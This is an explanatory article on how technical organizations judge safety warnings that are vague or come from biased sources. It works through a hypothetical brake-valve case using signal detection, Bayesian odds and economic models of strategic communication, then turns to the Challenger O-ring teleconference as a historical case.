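# How technical organizations weigh safety warnings that are vague or come from hostile sources

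## What makes a warning hard to weigh

A safety warning is a message to an organization that something it builds, runs or oversees may do serious harm. Aircraft makers, nuclear and financial regulators, software companies and AI laboratories get them from their own staff, customers, competitors, journalists and strangers. They usually get more than they can look into properly, so they have to decide which ones to act on, or at least check.

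In an invented case, an engineering manager at a company that makes train brakes receives two messages. One is from a trusted colleague of fifteen years, who has no data but says the new valve "doesn't feel right" and asks for someone to take another look before it ships. The other is from a competitor that lost the contract for the same trains. Its nine pages include part numbers, a test procedure and the claim that the valve's seal cracks below minus 20 degrees. If the claim holds up, the competitor may well get the contract back.

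The colleague's warning is vague, meaning that it leaves out what will fail, how, when or how likely the failure is, so nobody can test it as it stands. The competitor is a hostile source, meaning a person or organization that benefits if people believe the warning, or that the recipient sees as an opponent. A hostile source need not be malicious or wrong.

Vagueness is a feature of the message, while hostility is a feature of the relationship between sender and recipient, so a warning can have either one without the other. The colleague is friendly and vague, like the engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger but could not quantify the danger. The competitor is hostile and specific, like the rival money manager who sent US regulators a detailed case against the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

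A warning can also be friendly and specific. On December 7, 1941, the destroyer USS Ward attacked a submarine in the restricted area off Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, shortly before Japanese planes bombed the fleet. The captain's account, the U.S. Navy's *USS Ward, Report of Pearl Harbor Attack* (1941), puts the sighting of the conning tower at 6:37 a.m. Other warnings are both vague and from a hostile source. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its official report on the attacks of September 11, 2001, gives an example from early 1995. Abdul Hakim Murad, an accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners, told the Philippine authorities that he and another plotter had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. An enemy's account of a conversation, with no date attached, is almost impossible to test.

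It helps to treat vagueness and hostility separately because they need different solutions. More detail makes a warning less vague but does little about hostility, since a hostile source can invent details. Trust doesn't fix vagueness, because a manager may believe a colleague completely and still not know which part of a valve to test.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whatever the manager decides about a warning, there are four ways it can turn out.

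| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The organization acts** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The organization does not act** | Miss | Correct dismissal |

Few organizations keep good enough records to show how misses and false alarms are related, but the US National Weather Service does for tornadoes. Its forecasters issue warnings rather than receive them, and they don't have to judge a source's motives. But like a manager who receives a warning, they must decide whether to act on uncertain evidence.

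Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, analyzed 31 years of this record with signal detection theory, which separates how good the evidence is from how much of it people demand. In this analysis, every storm comes with some weight of evidence that it will produce a tornado. Storms that do produce one tend to show more evidence than storms that don't, but the two ranges overlap. Forecasters choose a threshold and issue a warning when the evidence exceeds it. Raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. To get fewer of both, forecasters need better evidence or a better reading of it, which reduces the overlap. The separation between the two ranges is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread.

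Forecasters warned ahead of 26% of tornadoes in 1986 and 70% in 2011. Brooks and Correia attribute part of the gain to forecasters getting better in the early 1990s at telling which storms would produce tornadoes, most likely because of a new radar system, and part to a lower threshold for issuing warnings later that decade. The destructive tornadoes of spring 2011 were followed by calls to cut false alarms. In 2012 forecasters seem to have raised their threshold, and they also began issuing shorter warnings. By 2016 they warned ahead of only 50% of tornadoes, while the share of warnings that were false alarms had fallen by roughly 10 percentage points. Their underlying skill stayed about the same. Most of the additional missed tornadoes were weak, which makes the decline somewhat less serious.

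The National Weather Service's official targets allow up to 71% of warnings to be false alarms and set a minimum of 72% for detection, on a somewhat different measure. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, found that the service had met the false-alarm target in nine of twelve years and had consistently missed the detection target.

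The same model applies to the warnings a manager receives. Suppose 1,000 warnings come in, 100 of them are true, and the evidence separates true warnings from false ones by 1.35 standard deviations, the top of the range that Brooks and Correia give for forecasters around 2010. The lower half of the table shows the results if better checking widens the separation to 2 standard deviations.

| Checking | Threshold for acting | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct dismissals |
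|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | Low | 70 | 30 | 184 | 716 |
| As it is | High | 50 | 50 | 80 | 820 |
| Better | Low | 88 | 12 | 184 | 716 |
| Better | High | 74 | 26 | 80 | 820 |

With the current checking, raising the threshold prevents 104 false alarms but adds 20 misses. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and often nobody has worked that out. Brooks and Correia knew of no estimate even for tornadoes. With better checking, the high threshold catches more of the true warnings than the low one does with the current checking, and produces fewer than half as many false alarms.

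### Why famous disasters mislead

In the first row of that table, the company dismisses 746 warnings, of which 30 are true. Those 30 may lead to accidents that are investigated and written about, while the other 716 sit in an archive, if anyone kept them. A reader who knows warnings only from disasters will therefore think that ignored warnings are usually right, when 96% of them here were wrong. Correct warnings also tend to go unrecognized when the company acts on them. If the manager replaces the valve, it never cracks on a train, and nobody can show for certain that it would have, so from the outside the warning looks like a false alarm.

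In the classic study of this problem, *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter tried to explain why the United States was unprepared for the attack even though American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes and Washington had many warnings. According to the History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, she concluded that the signals were mixed in with masses of incomplete and conflicting data, which she called noise. Some reports pointed to Pearl Harbor, but others pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier signs of an attack had come to nothing, and each one had made the country a little less alert.

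Sixty years later the noise was, if anything, worse. In August 1998 US intelligence received a report of Libyans who wanted to fly a plane into the World Trade Center. Nobody could corroborate it, and although the target and method matched those of the September 11 attacks, the people did not. Richard Clarke, then the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the 9/11 Commission that there had been tens of thousands of warnings of terrorist threats, probably hundreds of thousands. But the Commission did not accept noise as a full excuse. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never analyzed how an aircraft might be used as a weapon, and the Commission believed such an analysis would soon have shown the need to look for a suicide attacker able to fly a large jet. In the table's terms, the agencies could have improved their checking.

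Even someone with a complete archive would have trouble judging a past warning fairly, because knowing the outcome changes how the evidence looks. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found a way to measure this effect, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In *Hindsight bias*, he names Wohlstetter's book as a strong influence.

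Fischhoff had students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and assign probabilities totaling 100% to four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had really happened, so three of the four were told something false. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four events, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who were told an outcome had happened rated it more likely than students who were told no outcome. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, and the largest was 23.4, for a British victory over the Gurkas (57% against 34%).

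Beliefs about the outcome also affected which details the students considered relevant. One line of the passage said that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one run, students who believed the British had won rated the line's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while students who had heard no outcome rated it at 4.28. This is a small example of Wohlstetter's point that people use the outcome to pick out which details were signals.

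Fischhoff also tried to remove the effect. He asked 80 more students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but the gap shrank only to 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess how students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Accident investigators are in much the same position when they judge what the engineers should have seen.

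Attempts to replicate the hindsight study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, gave the "ignore the outcome" task to 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. There is also some evidence that people can set an outcome aside. In the experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who first judged an outcome in hindsight put its probability at 59% on average, then lowered it to 49% when the instructions switched to foresight. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend a good deal on how the question is asked. A ten-point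 difference is also too small to make an obscure memo look like an obvious warning. The larger distortion is probably that disasters determine which warnings people remember.

### The steps a warning passes through

A warning can get lost at any of five steps: receipt, judgment of source and content, checking, decision, and a reply to the sender. The USS Ward's message was received. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that it then set off a round of telephone calls, and that when it reached Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, he was not at all certain that the attack was real. There had been false reports of submarines before. The officers were still skeptical when the planes arrived about an hour later.

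The manager has already received both messages, though the competitor's might never have reached them if it had gone to a general address that nobody reads. The manager now has to judge how far to trust each sender and how plausible each claim is, and could easily let the answer to one question stand in for the other. The manager can check the competitor's claim with a cold chamber and a few valves, but needs to talk to the colleague before anyone can design a test of the colleague's claim.

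A manager who receives a warning can usually act on it, dismiss it, or wait. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which uses decision analysis to re-examine Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's central choice as whether to raise the alarm now or wait until more is known. Waiting improves the evidence but leaves less time to act on it. If the warning is about valves that ship on Friday, ordering a two-week test amounts to dismissing it unless the manager also holds the shipment.

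Replying to a vague warning is often the only way to get the missing detail, but busy people skip it because it looks like a courtesy. If a colleague warns that a valve feels wrong and the manager asks when that started, the colleague may remember that it was during the cold-weather trials.

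## How much a biased source's warning should count

The brake company's manager can learn more from the colleague by asking questions. Questioning the competitor works less well, because the competitor wants the contract back. So the manager has to work out how much the competitor's warning should change anyone's opinion of the valve. Probability theory gives a way to calculate this if the manager can roughly estimate how readily the competitor complains.

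### From odds before to odds after

Suppose every new valve design makes somebody in the company worry about its seal, and 5% of these worries have been about a real danger. That 5% is the base rate, the share of warnings of a given kind that are about a real danger. As odds, it is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

An engineer from another department, with no stake in the valve, then reviews the design. This engineer warns in 80% of the cases where the danger is real and in 10% where it isn't. Out of 2,000 designs, 100 have a dangerous seal, and the engineer warns about 80 of them. The engineer also warns about 190 of the 1,900 sound designs. Of the 270 warnings, 80 are true, so a warning from this engineer means about a 30% chance of real danger.

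The general rule follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(danger, given a warning) = P(danger) × P(warning, given danger) ÷ P(warning)

P(no danger, given a warning) = P(no danger) × P(warning, given no danger) ÷ P(warning)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(warning) and leaves:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. For the neutral engineer, it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, which is 8 chances in 27, the same 30%.

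The hostile competitor would complain about 95% of the dangerous designs, since its staff look hard for faults and gain by reporting them, but it would also complain about 60% of the sound ones. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, so it raises the odds of danger from 1:19 to about 1:12, or a probability of about 8%. The competitor catches more real faults than the neutral engineer does, but its warning is much weaker evidence because it so often complains about sound designs. Warnings from a friendly colleague who frets about every product are weak evidence for the same reason.

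The warning still raises the probability of danger from 5% to 8%. A warning lowers that probability only if its ratio is below 1, which would mean that the competitor complains more readily about sound valves than about dangerous ones. A rival that wants the valve to fail in service might do that, but it would be unusual. Anyone who treats an enemy's complaint as evidence that the valve is safe is assuming that the enemy behaves this way.

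The nine pages also contain details that the manager can check. One is that the seals use a rubber that its manufacturer rates only to minus 15 degrees. Suppose that when the competitor complains, a detail like this proves true for 70% of the dangerous designs and 5% of the sound ones. The manager confirms the rating in the purchase records. This finding has a likelihood ratio of 14, so the odds of real danger rise from 1:12 to 14:12, and the probability from 8% to 54%. If the detail had been false, the probability would have fallen to 2.6%, lower than before the competitor wrote. Offering details is therefore a risk for the competitor, which is a good reason to ask for them.

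The competitor's silence is also evidence. It would stay silent on 5% of the dangerous designs and 40% of the sound ones, a ratio of one to eight, so if it has no complaint, the chance of danger drops to about 0.7%. The neutral engineer's silence would lower it only to 1.2%, so silence from the eager critic is more reassuring. This assumes that the competitor has taken a valve apart and was free to complain, since a company that has never seen the valve would be silent even if it were dangerous.

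### When to act and when to check

Whether 8% is enough to stop the shipment depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit, perhaps a month's delay, and a miss cost 9, and let right decisions cost nothing. If the chance of danger is p, stopping the shipment has an expected loss of 1 × (1 − p), and letting it go has an expected loss of 9 × p. Stopping is better when 9p is larger than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/10. In general:

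threshold for acting = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The neutral engineer's 30% is above the 10% threshold, and the competitor's 8% is below it. The formula doesn't include the source of the warning. The manager already accounted for the competitor's bias when calculating the 8% from the 95% and 60%, so setting a higher threshold for hostile sources would count the bias twice.

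At 8%, the manager shouldn't stop the shipment on the competitor's word, because stopping it has an expected loss of 0.92 and dismissing the warning has one of 0.69. But if a cold-chamber test always gives the right answer and running it adds a loss of 0.1, testing first reduces the expected loss to 0.1, which is 0.59 less than dismissing the warning.

Somebody has to pay for the new seals even when the danger is real. If acting always carries a loss of 1 and ignoring a real danger carries a loss of 10, the threshold for acting is still 10%. The expected loss is 0.18 with the test and 0.77 without it, so the test saves as much as it did when acting on a real danger was assumed to cost nothing.

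The last column of this table shows the highest price at which a perfect test would pay for itself, using the first set of costs.

| What the manager has heard | Chance of real danger | Better choice without a test | Most a perfect test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the usual worry | 5% | Ship | 0.45 |
| Neutral engineer warns | 30% | Stop | 0.70 |
| Neutral engineer has no complaint | 1.2% | Ship | 0.10 |
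| Competitor warns | 8% | Ship | 0.69 |
| Competitor warns, detail checks out | 54% | Stop | 0.46 |
| Competitor warns, detail is false | 2.6% | Ship | 0.23 |
| Competitor has no complaint | 0.7% | Ship | 0.06 |

The competitor's warning and the neutral engineer's should lead to opposite decisions, but they justify spending almost the same amount on a test. A test is worth most when the manager is close to the threshold, because either choice is then most likely to be a costly mistake. If a test costs 0.1, the company should test even the designs that have raised only the usual worry. If it has just one cold chamber, it can use the warnings to help decide which valves to test first.

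Quicker, less reliable checks can also be worth doing. Looking up the rubber's rating in the purchase records takes an afternoon. It misses 30% of the dangerous designs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, but it cuts the expected loss from 0.69 to 0.25.

These conclusions depend on numbers that a real manager would have to guess. If the competitor complains about only 30% of sound designs instead of 60%, its warning implies a 14% chance of danger, and the manager should stop the shipment. Few companies know their rivals well enough to tell 30% from 60%. The case for the test depends much less on these guesses, because at a price of 0.1 the test is worth running whenever the chance of danger is between 1.1% and 90%.

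The harm from each kind of error is just as uncertain, and for brakes a miss could easily be 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold would then be 0.1%, and every row of the table would be above it, including the one in which the competitor has no complaint. A company that followed the formula without testing anything would never ship a valve. When a miss is that bad, most of the useful work is finding better checks.

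### Talk that nobody can verify

The example assumed the 60% figure, but a real competitor chooses how often to complain about a sound valve. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic economic model of such choices. A sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Sending a message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the receiver can't verify the message.

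In the model's standard example, applied to the valve, the fault has a severity between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The manager wants a response that matches the severity. The competitor knows the severity and wants a response 10 points stronger. If the manager believed the competitor's figures, the competitor would add 10 to the true severity. If the manager caught on and subtracted 10, the competitor would add 20, and soon the manager could learn nothing from the figures.

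The competitor can still report honestly if it has only two words to choose from. Suppose "minor" means a severity below 30 and "serious" means one above 30. The manager responds with 15 to "minor" and 65 to "serious", the middle of each range. At a severity of exactly 30, the competitor wants a response of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so either word suits it equally well. It prefers the weaker response below 30 and the stronger one above 30, so it gains nothing by lying.

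The number of grades of severity that the competitor's messages can distinguish depends on how far apart the two sides are. If the competitor wants a response only 1 point stronger than the manager does, up to seven grades are possible. At 25 points or more, the messages can't distinguish any grades, and the manager should ignore them completely. In general, messages reveal only the range in which the truth lies, and they can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. The paper's proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, but the theorem itself was right.

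So there is little point in asking a hostile critic to rate a danger from 1 to 10. A critic's reassurance also deserves more attention than a critic's warning, because in the example "minor" narrows the severity to a 30-point range and "serious" only to a 70-point range.

In theory, a receiver who hears from more than one sender about more than one issue can learn the full truth by playing the senders off against each other. Vespa and Wilson tested this in the laboratory in *Communication with Multiple Senders*. Receivers learned the full truth in some settings, but usually they learned only part of it. The senders exaggerated, roughly as one version of the theory predicts, and the receivers used various rules of thumb to interpret them. Hearing two exaggerated accounts and splitting the difference therefore probably won't give a manager the full truth.

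### Facts that a rival can prove

A biased source's warning becomes far more useful when the source can hide facts but can't forge them. Suppose the competitor has tested 100 of the valves in the cold and knows how many cracked. It can publish the laboratory's signed report or withhold it. The manager knows that the test took place, that any result from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that the competitor wants the number to look high.

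A manager who hears nothing might guess 50, the average. But then the competitor would publish any number above 50, so silence would mean a number between 0 and 50, and the best guess would be 25. A competitor that found 30 cracked valves would then also want to publish. Silence would now mean 25 or fewer, and the same reasoning repeats until the competitor publishes every result except zero. A skeptical manager can therefore treat a missing number as the lowest one possible, and this skepticism makes the competitor publish.

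*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) works out when this reasoning holds. If the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the interested party wants, a single biased source may be enough. A manager who had no idea that the competitor ran a test would learn nothing from its silence. Competition between sources doesn't generally make up for this ignorance, but it can if their interests are opposed strongly enough. As Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some source wants it known.

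The condition looks easy to meet for the brake valve, because the competitor wants people to know if the seal cracks and the manufacturer wants them to know if it holds. It can fail if both companies buy their seals from the same supplier, since the competitor then has good reason to leave the seal alone and complain about the valve's spring or price instead. Rivals are good at exposing each other's faults, except the ones they share, so a company needs a regulator, a customer or a whistleblower to expose those.

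In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019), Kartik, Lee and Suen found that having more senders can also leave the listener worse off when disclosing facts is expensive. Each sender may reveal less because others might disclose the facts instead. For example, if ten railways have each noticed a cracked seal, each may wait for another to report it.

### Why critics dig

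The discussion so far has assumed that the competitor already has the information. In practice somebody has to buy the valves, cool them and count the cracks, and the manager's friends may not make the effort. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who decides how hard to search for evidence and then whether to disclose it. An adviser who disagrees with the decision maker withholds more but also searches harder, partly in the hope of changing the decision maker's mind and partly because, when an opponent reports nothing, the decision maker suspects them of hiding evidence that hurts their case.

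In the model, an adviser who disagrees slightly with the decision maker is more useful than one who fully agrees, because the disagreement gives the adviser a motive to search for evidence and little reason to hide it. The case for relying on an outright enemy is weaker, since the harm from what an enemy withholds could outweigh the benefit of the extra effort. The result also requires that the decision maker keep the final say, because an adviser who can decide alone has nobody to persuade. In the brake case, the manager should read the competitor's research but shouldn't let the competitor choose the remedy.

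Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked why anyone would deliberately set up a system of partisans, as courts do with prosecutors and defense lawyers. They argued that an organization's decision is often easier to verify than what its investigators knew, so the organization has to pay investigators according to the decision.

A numerical example, based on the model as described in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), shows the difficulty. Suppose the brake company wants one engineer to look both for reasons to delay the valve and for reasons to ship it early. Each search takes 1 unit of effort and has a 30% chance of finding something. The company pays a bonus if the findings move the shipping date. An engineer who searches on one side earns the bonus 30% of the time, but searching on both sides raises that to only 42%, because the findings cancel out when both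 searches succeed. The second search adds 12 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least 8.3 to make it worthwhile. On average, the company then pays 3.5 for 2 units of effort.

If one engineer argues for delay and another for early shipping, each wins the bonus 21% of the time. A bonus of 4.8 is enough, and the company pays 2 on average. If each search had a 50% chance of success, a second search would not raise a single engineer's chance of winning the bonus, so no bonus would be large enough to motivate it.

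A hostile source builds the case against the brake company at its own expense. Short sellers have much the same incentive, because they profit when a company's share price falls. The brake company still has to prepare its own defense.

Beniers and colleagues also argue that it's cheaper to let one engineer finish searching and then reward the other for answering what the first one found. If both search at the same time and one finds something early, the other can at best bring the decision back to the original date, and will stop working unless the company pays for that result as well. Searching in turn takes longer, which matters if the valves ship on Friday, but otherwise it suits an outside warning well because the critic has already finished.

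### Warnings that put the sender at risk

A competitor risks little by complaining, but an employee who reports a supervisor may lose their job. That risk affects how much an employee's report or silence should count as evidence.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an organization with three players: its head, an employee who may be misbehaving, and a potential whistleblower whose reports nobody can verify. Suppose the head office audits a team only when somebody on it complains. The supervisor then knows from any audit that somebody complained. If only one engineer could have known about the problem, the supervisor can threaten in advance to end that engineer's career if an audit happens. The engineer keeps quiet, so no audit comes and the supervisor never has to carry out the threat.

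Responding to every complaint can therefore stop people from complaining. The head office can address this by making an audit weaker evidence that someone complained. If it also audits three in ten of the teams that nobody has complained about, the supervisor will sometimes face an audit even though the engineer stayed silent. The supervisor must then either punish a loyal and perhaps valuable employee or reveal that the threat was empty. In the model, the head office must deliberately weaken the link between reports and interventions. For safety reports, random audits do this better than ignoring some complaints, although they cost more.

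When engineers are afraid to speak up, their silence is also almost no evidence that the valve is safe. If fear makes the neutral engineer only a quarter as likely to give a warning, warnings come in 20% of the dangerous cases and 2.5% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio of a warning is still 8, so the manager should take it just as seriously as before. But the engineer's silence now lowers the chance of danger only to 4.1%, compared with 1.2% before.

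### When motive matters

The valve's designers will probably answer the nine pages by saying that the competitor just wants the contract back. This is an ad hominem, an attack on the person making an argument, which textbooks have traditionally listed as a fallacy. But the philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) that pointing out bias can be a reasonable way to lower the weight of someone's testimony, as when a lawyer cross-examines a witness who stands to inherit. It becomes a fallacy when people treat it as a refutation. The worst form is "poisoning the well", which means declaring a source so committed to one side that nothing it says deserves a hearing.

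The arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. The competitor's motive matters a great deal for the part of the warning that rests on the competitor's word, because it explains why the competitor complains about 60% of sound valves while the neutral engineer complains about 10%. But the motive can't change the rubber's rating, which the manager has read in the company's own purchase records. The competitor's wish for the contract is a good reason not to act at 8%, but it doesn't justify leaving the records unopened or dismissing what they show. The same reasoning underlies the practice of grading a source and its information separately.

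The competitor's motive matters only because it can affect which facts the competitor reports. The competitor may report truthfully that two seals cracked at minus 25 degrees, but if 1% of ordinary seals crack at that temperature, anyone who tests 200 will find about two. The manager should therefore ask how many valves the competitor tested and what happened to the rest, and then check the answer.

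The designers also have a motive. They would probably call the valve safe whether or not it was, so their assurance, like the competitor's warning, has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A manager who discounts the warning because of the competitor's interest but accepts the designers' assurance has corrected for only one side's bias.

### Several critics with one source

A week later, four more critics say that the seal cracks. If each critic's warning has the same likelihood ratio as the competitor's, 1.6, and all of them reached the conclusion independently, the manager can multiply the ratios. Two such warnings raise the chance of danger to 12%, already above the threshold for acting. Five raise it to 34%, slightly higher than a single warning from a neutral engineer would.

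But suppose the four critics have only read the competitor's nine pages and passed them on. They would have done so whether the pages were right or wrong, so each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance of danger stays at 8%. Critics are independent if, were the manager already to know whether the seal was sound, hearing from one would not help predict what the next would say. Critics can fail this test even if they haven't shared a document, as when two firms that would split the contract have the same reason to complain about a sound valve.

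Critics may also influence each other. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser and several potential victims who decide whether to report. When the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains from the crime, each victim is more willing to report if the others do, and the reports can become almost worthless as evidence. One proposed remedy is to reduce the punishment to make the reports more informative.

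Critics who heard of a problem from the same source can still add evidence if they investigate it themselves, so the manager should ask each of them how they know. A trade magazine and a union that only cite the competitor's test add no evidence, but a railway that read about the test, inspected its own trains and found a cracked seal does, even though it would never have looked without the competitor's complaint.

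## Warnings that could not be quantified: Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of January 27, 1986, managers at NASA, the US space agency, asked an engineer named Roger Boisjoly to quantify a danger, and he couldn't. The space shuttle Challenger took off the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and a pair of thin rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. At ignition the pressure bent the metal and opened a gap at the joint, which the rings had to fill within about 0.6 seconds. The second ring was supposed to stop any hot gas that leaked past the first, which the engineers called blow-by. But tests had shown that the bending could pull the second ring away from the metal, and in December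 1982 NASA officially stopped counting it as a backup.

### The cold launch of January 1985

On January 24, 1985, a shuttle launched after several days of record cold in Florida. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters had been at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight. When Boisjoly inspected the recovered boosters, he found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black. He suspected that the cold had stiffened the rubber.

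Boisjoly writes in *Pre-Disaster Background* that NASA managers insisted on softening the point about low temperature for the higher review boards. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found documents consistent with his account. An 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a factor had shrunk, by the top-level review, to a single chart that didn't mention temperature.

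In March, Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson tested the suspicion with two flat plates. He squeezed a ring between them, brought everything to a set temperature and pulled the plates apart somewhat more slowly than a real joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended. The test evidently left something out, since shuttles had flown at 75°F and come back. Gas pressure may have helped push the rings into place. Still, the experiment was cheap and its result alarming, and Boisjoly said Thiokol's engineering managers thought the result too sensitive to release. NASA first saw the figures in July.

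By then, engineers had found worse damage from a flight in April. The first ring in one booster's nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded it to a depth of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum in Thiokol's model. The second ring was damaged too. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which oversaw the boosters, put a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's.

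On July 31 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. If the same thing happened in a joint between segments, he said, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team to fix the problem.

This warning was quite specific compared with most, since it named the part, how it would fail and the consequence. Its only estimate of probability was the figure of speech, and it didn't mention cold.

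Thiokol set up the team but gave it little help. Boisjoly complained in October that his laboratory was still waiting for a piece of test equipment because the purchase had to go through six to eight people. Robert Ebeling, a manager on the project, began a report that month with the word "HELP!" In December, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who proposed this, told the Presidential Commission that he had done so because he was asked to.

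### The teleconference

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected a low of 18°F overnight and about 26°F at liftoff. Ebeling called the Thiokol engineers together, and they agreed that these temperatures were far outside the range they had tested or flown. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center, told the Presidential Commission that he had asked them to recommend a launch temperature and give reasons for it. The engineers had less than an hour to prepare their charts.

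The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the launch team in Florida. Boisjoly explained that a cold ring is harder, so using it to seal the gap would be like plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. A cold ring would also take longer to seat. If the first ring failed within 170 milliseconds of ignition, the second would probably seal, but after 330 milliseconds it probably wouldn't.

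NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he had no data beyond what was on the charts and had been trying to get more since October. All he knew was that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone argued that temperature couldn't be the explanation because a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had much more of it.

Lund then gave the engineers' recommendation, which was not to launch with the rings below 53°F. They expected the rings to be about 29°F. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, and Kilminster said he couldn't recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy argued that the data didn't change the case for flying. He also said that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on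 the eve of a launch, and that with a 53°F limit the shuttle might not fly until April, though he later couldn't remember exactly when he had said so.

Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for thirty. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Boisjoly recalled that none of the managers responded and that both engineers gave up. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then decided, without the engineers, to recommend the launch.

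Kilminster read out the reasons from a handwritten list, which Boisjoly reproduces in *Telecon Meeting*. The rings would be 20 degrees colder than ever before, so they would be harder and take longer to seat, and more gas might get past. But the temperature data were "not conclusive", the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen on the cold flight, and the second ring would seal if the first didn't. This last point relied on the second ring, which NASA had stopped counting as a backup in 1982.

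When Stanley Reinartz of NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke, and Hardy took the silence as agreement. In the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Boisjoly says he was so upset that he doesn't remember the question. An engineer who has just lost an argument with his own bosses is unlikely to reopen it in front of their customer, so Boisjoly's silence was very weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

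The head of the shuttle program, the launch director and two other top officials told the Presidential Commission that they hadn't heard about the objection before the launch. The launch director said he would have stopped the countdown if he had known, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

### Who had to prove what

The burden of proof falls either on those who say a system is safe or on those who say it isn't. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that on this evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he noticed the switch only days later. Boisjoly described the call the same way.

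Others who took part disagreed. Hardy thought the discussion was much like earlier ones about flight readiness, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Nobody announced a new rule, so the best evidence for a shift is how the argument ended. Mulloy and Kilminster both called the data inconclusive. As Boisjoly points out, inconclusive data should have stopped the launch if Thiokol had to show that the shuttle was safe. Such data would permit a launch only if the objectors had to show that it was dangerous.

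The engineers could hardly have met that standard anyway. Challenger's boosters had six joints between segments, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, observed that five of them held. If Boisjoly had predicted that all the seals would fail in the cold, he would have been wrong about five of the six, even though one failure was enough to kill the crew.

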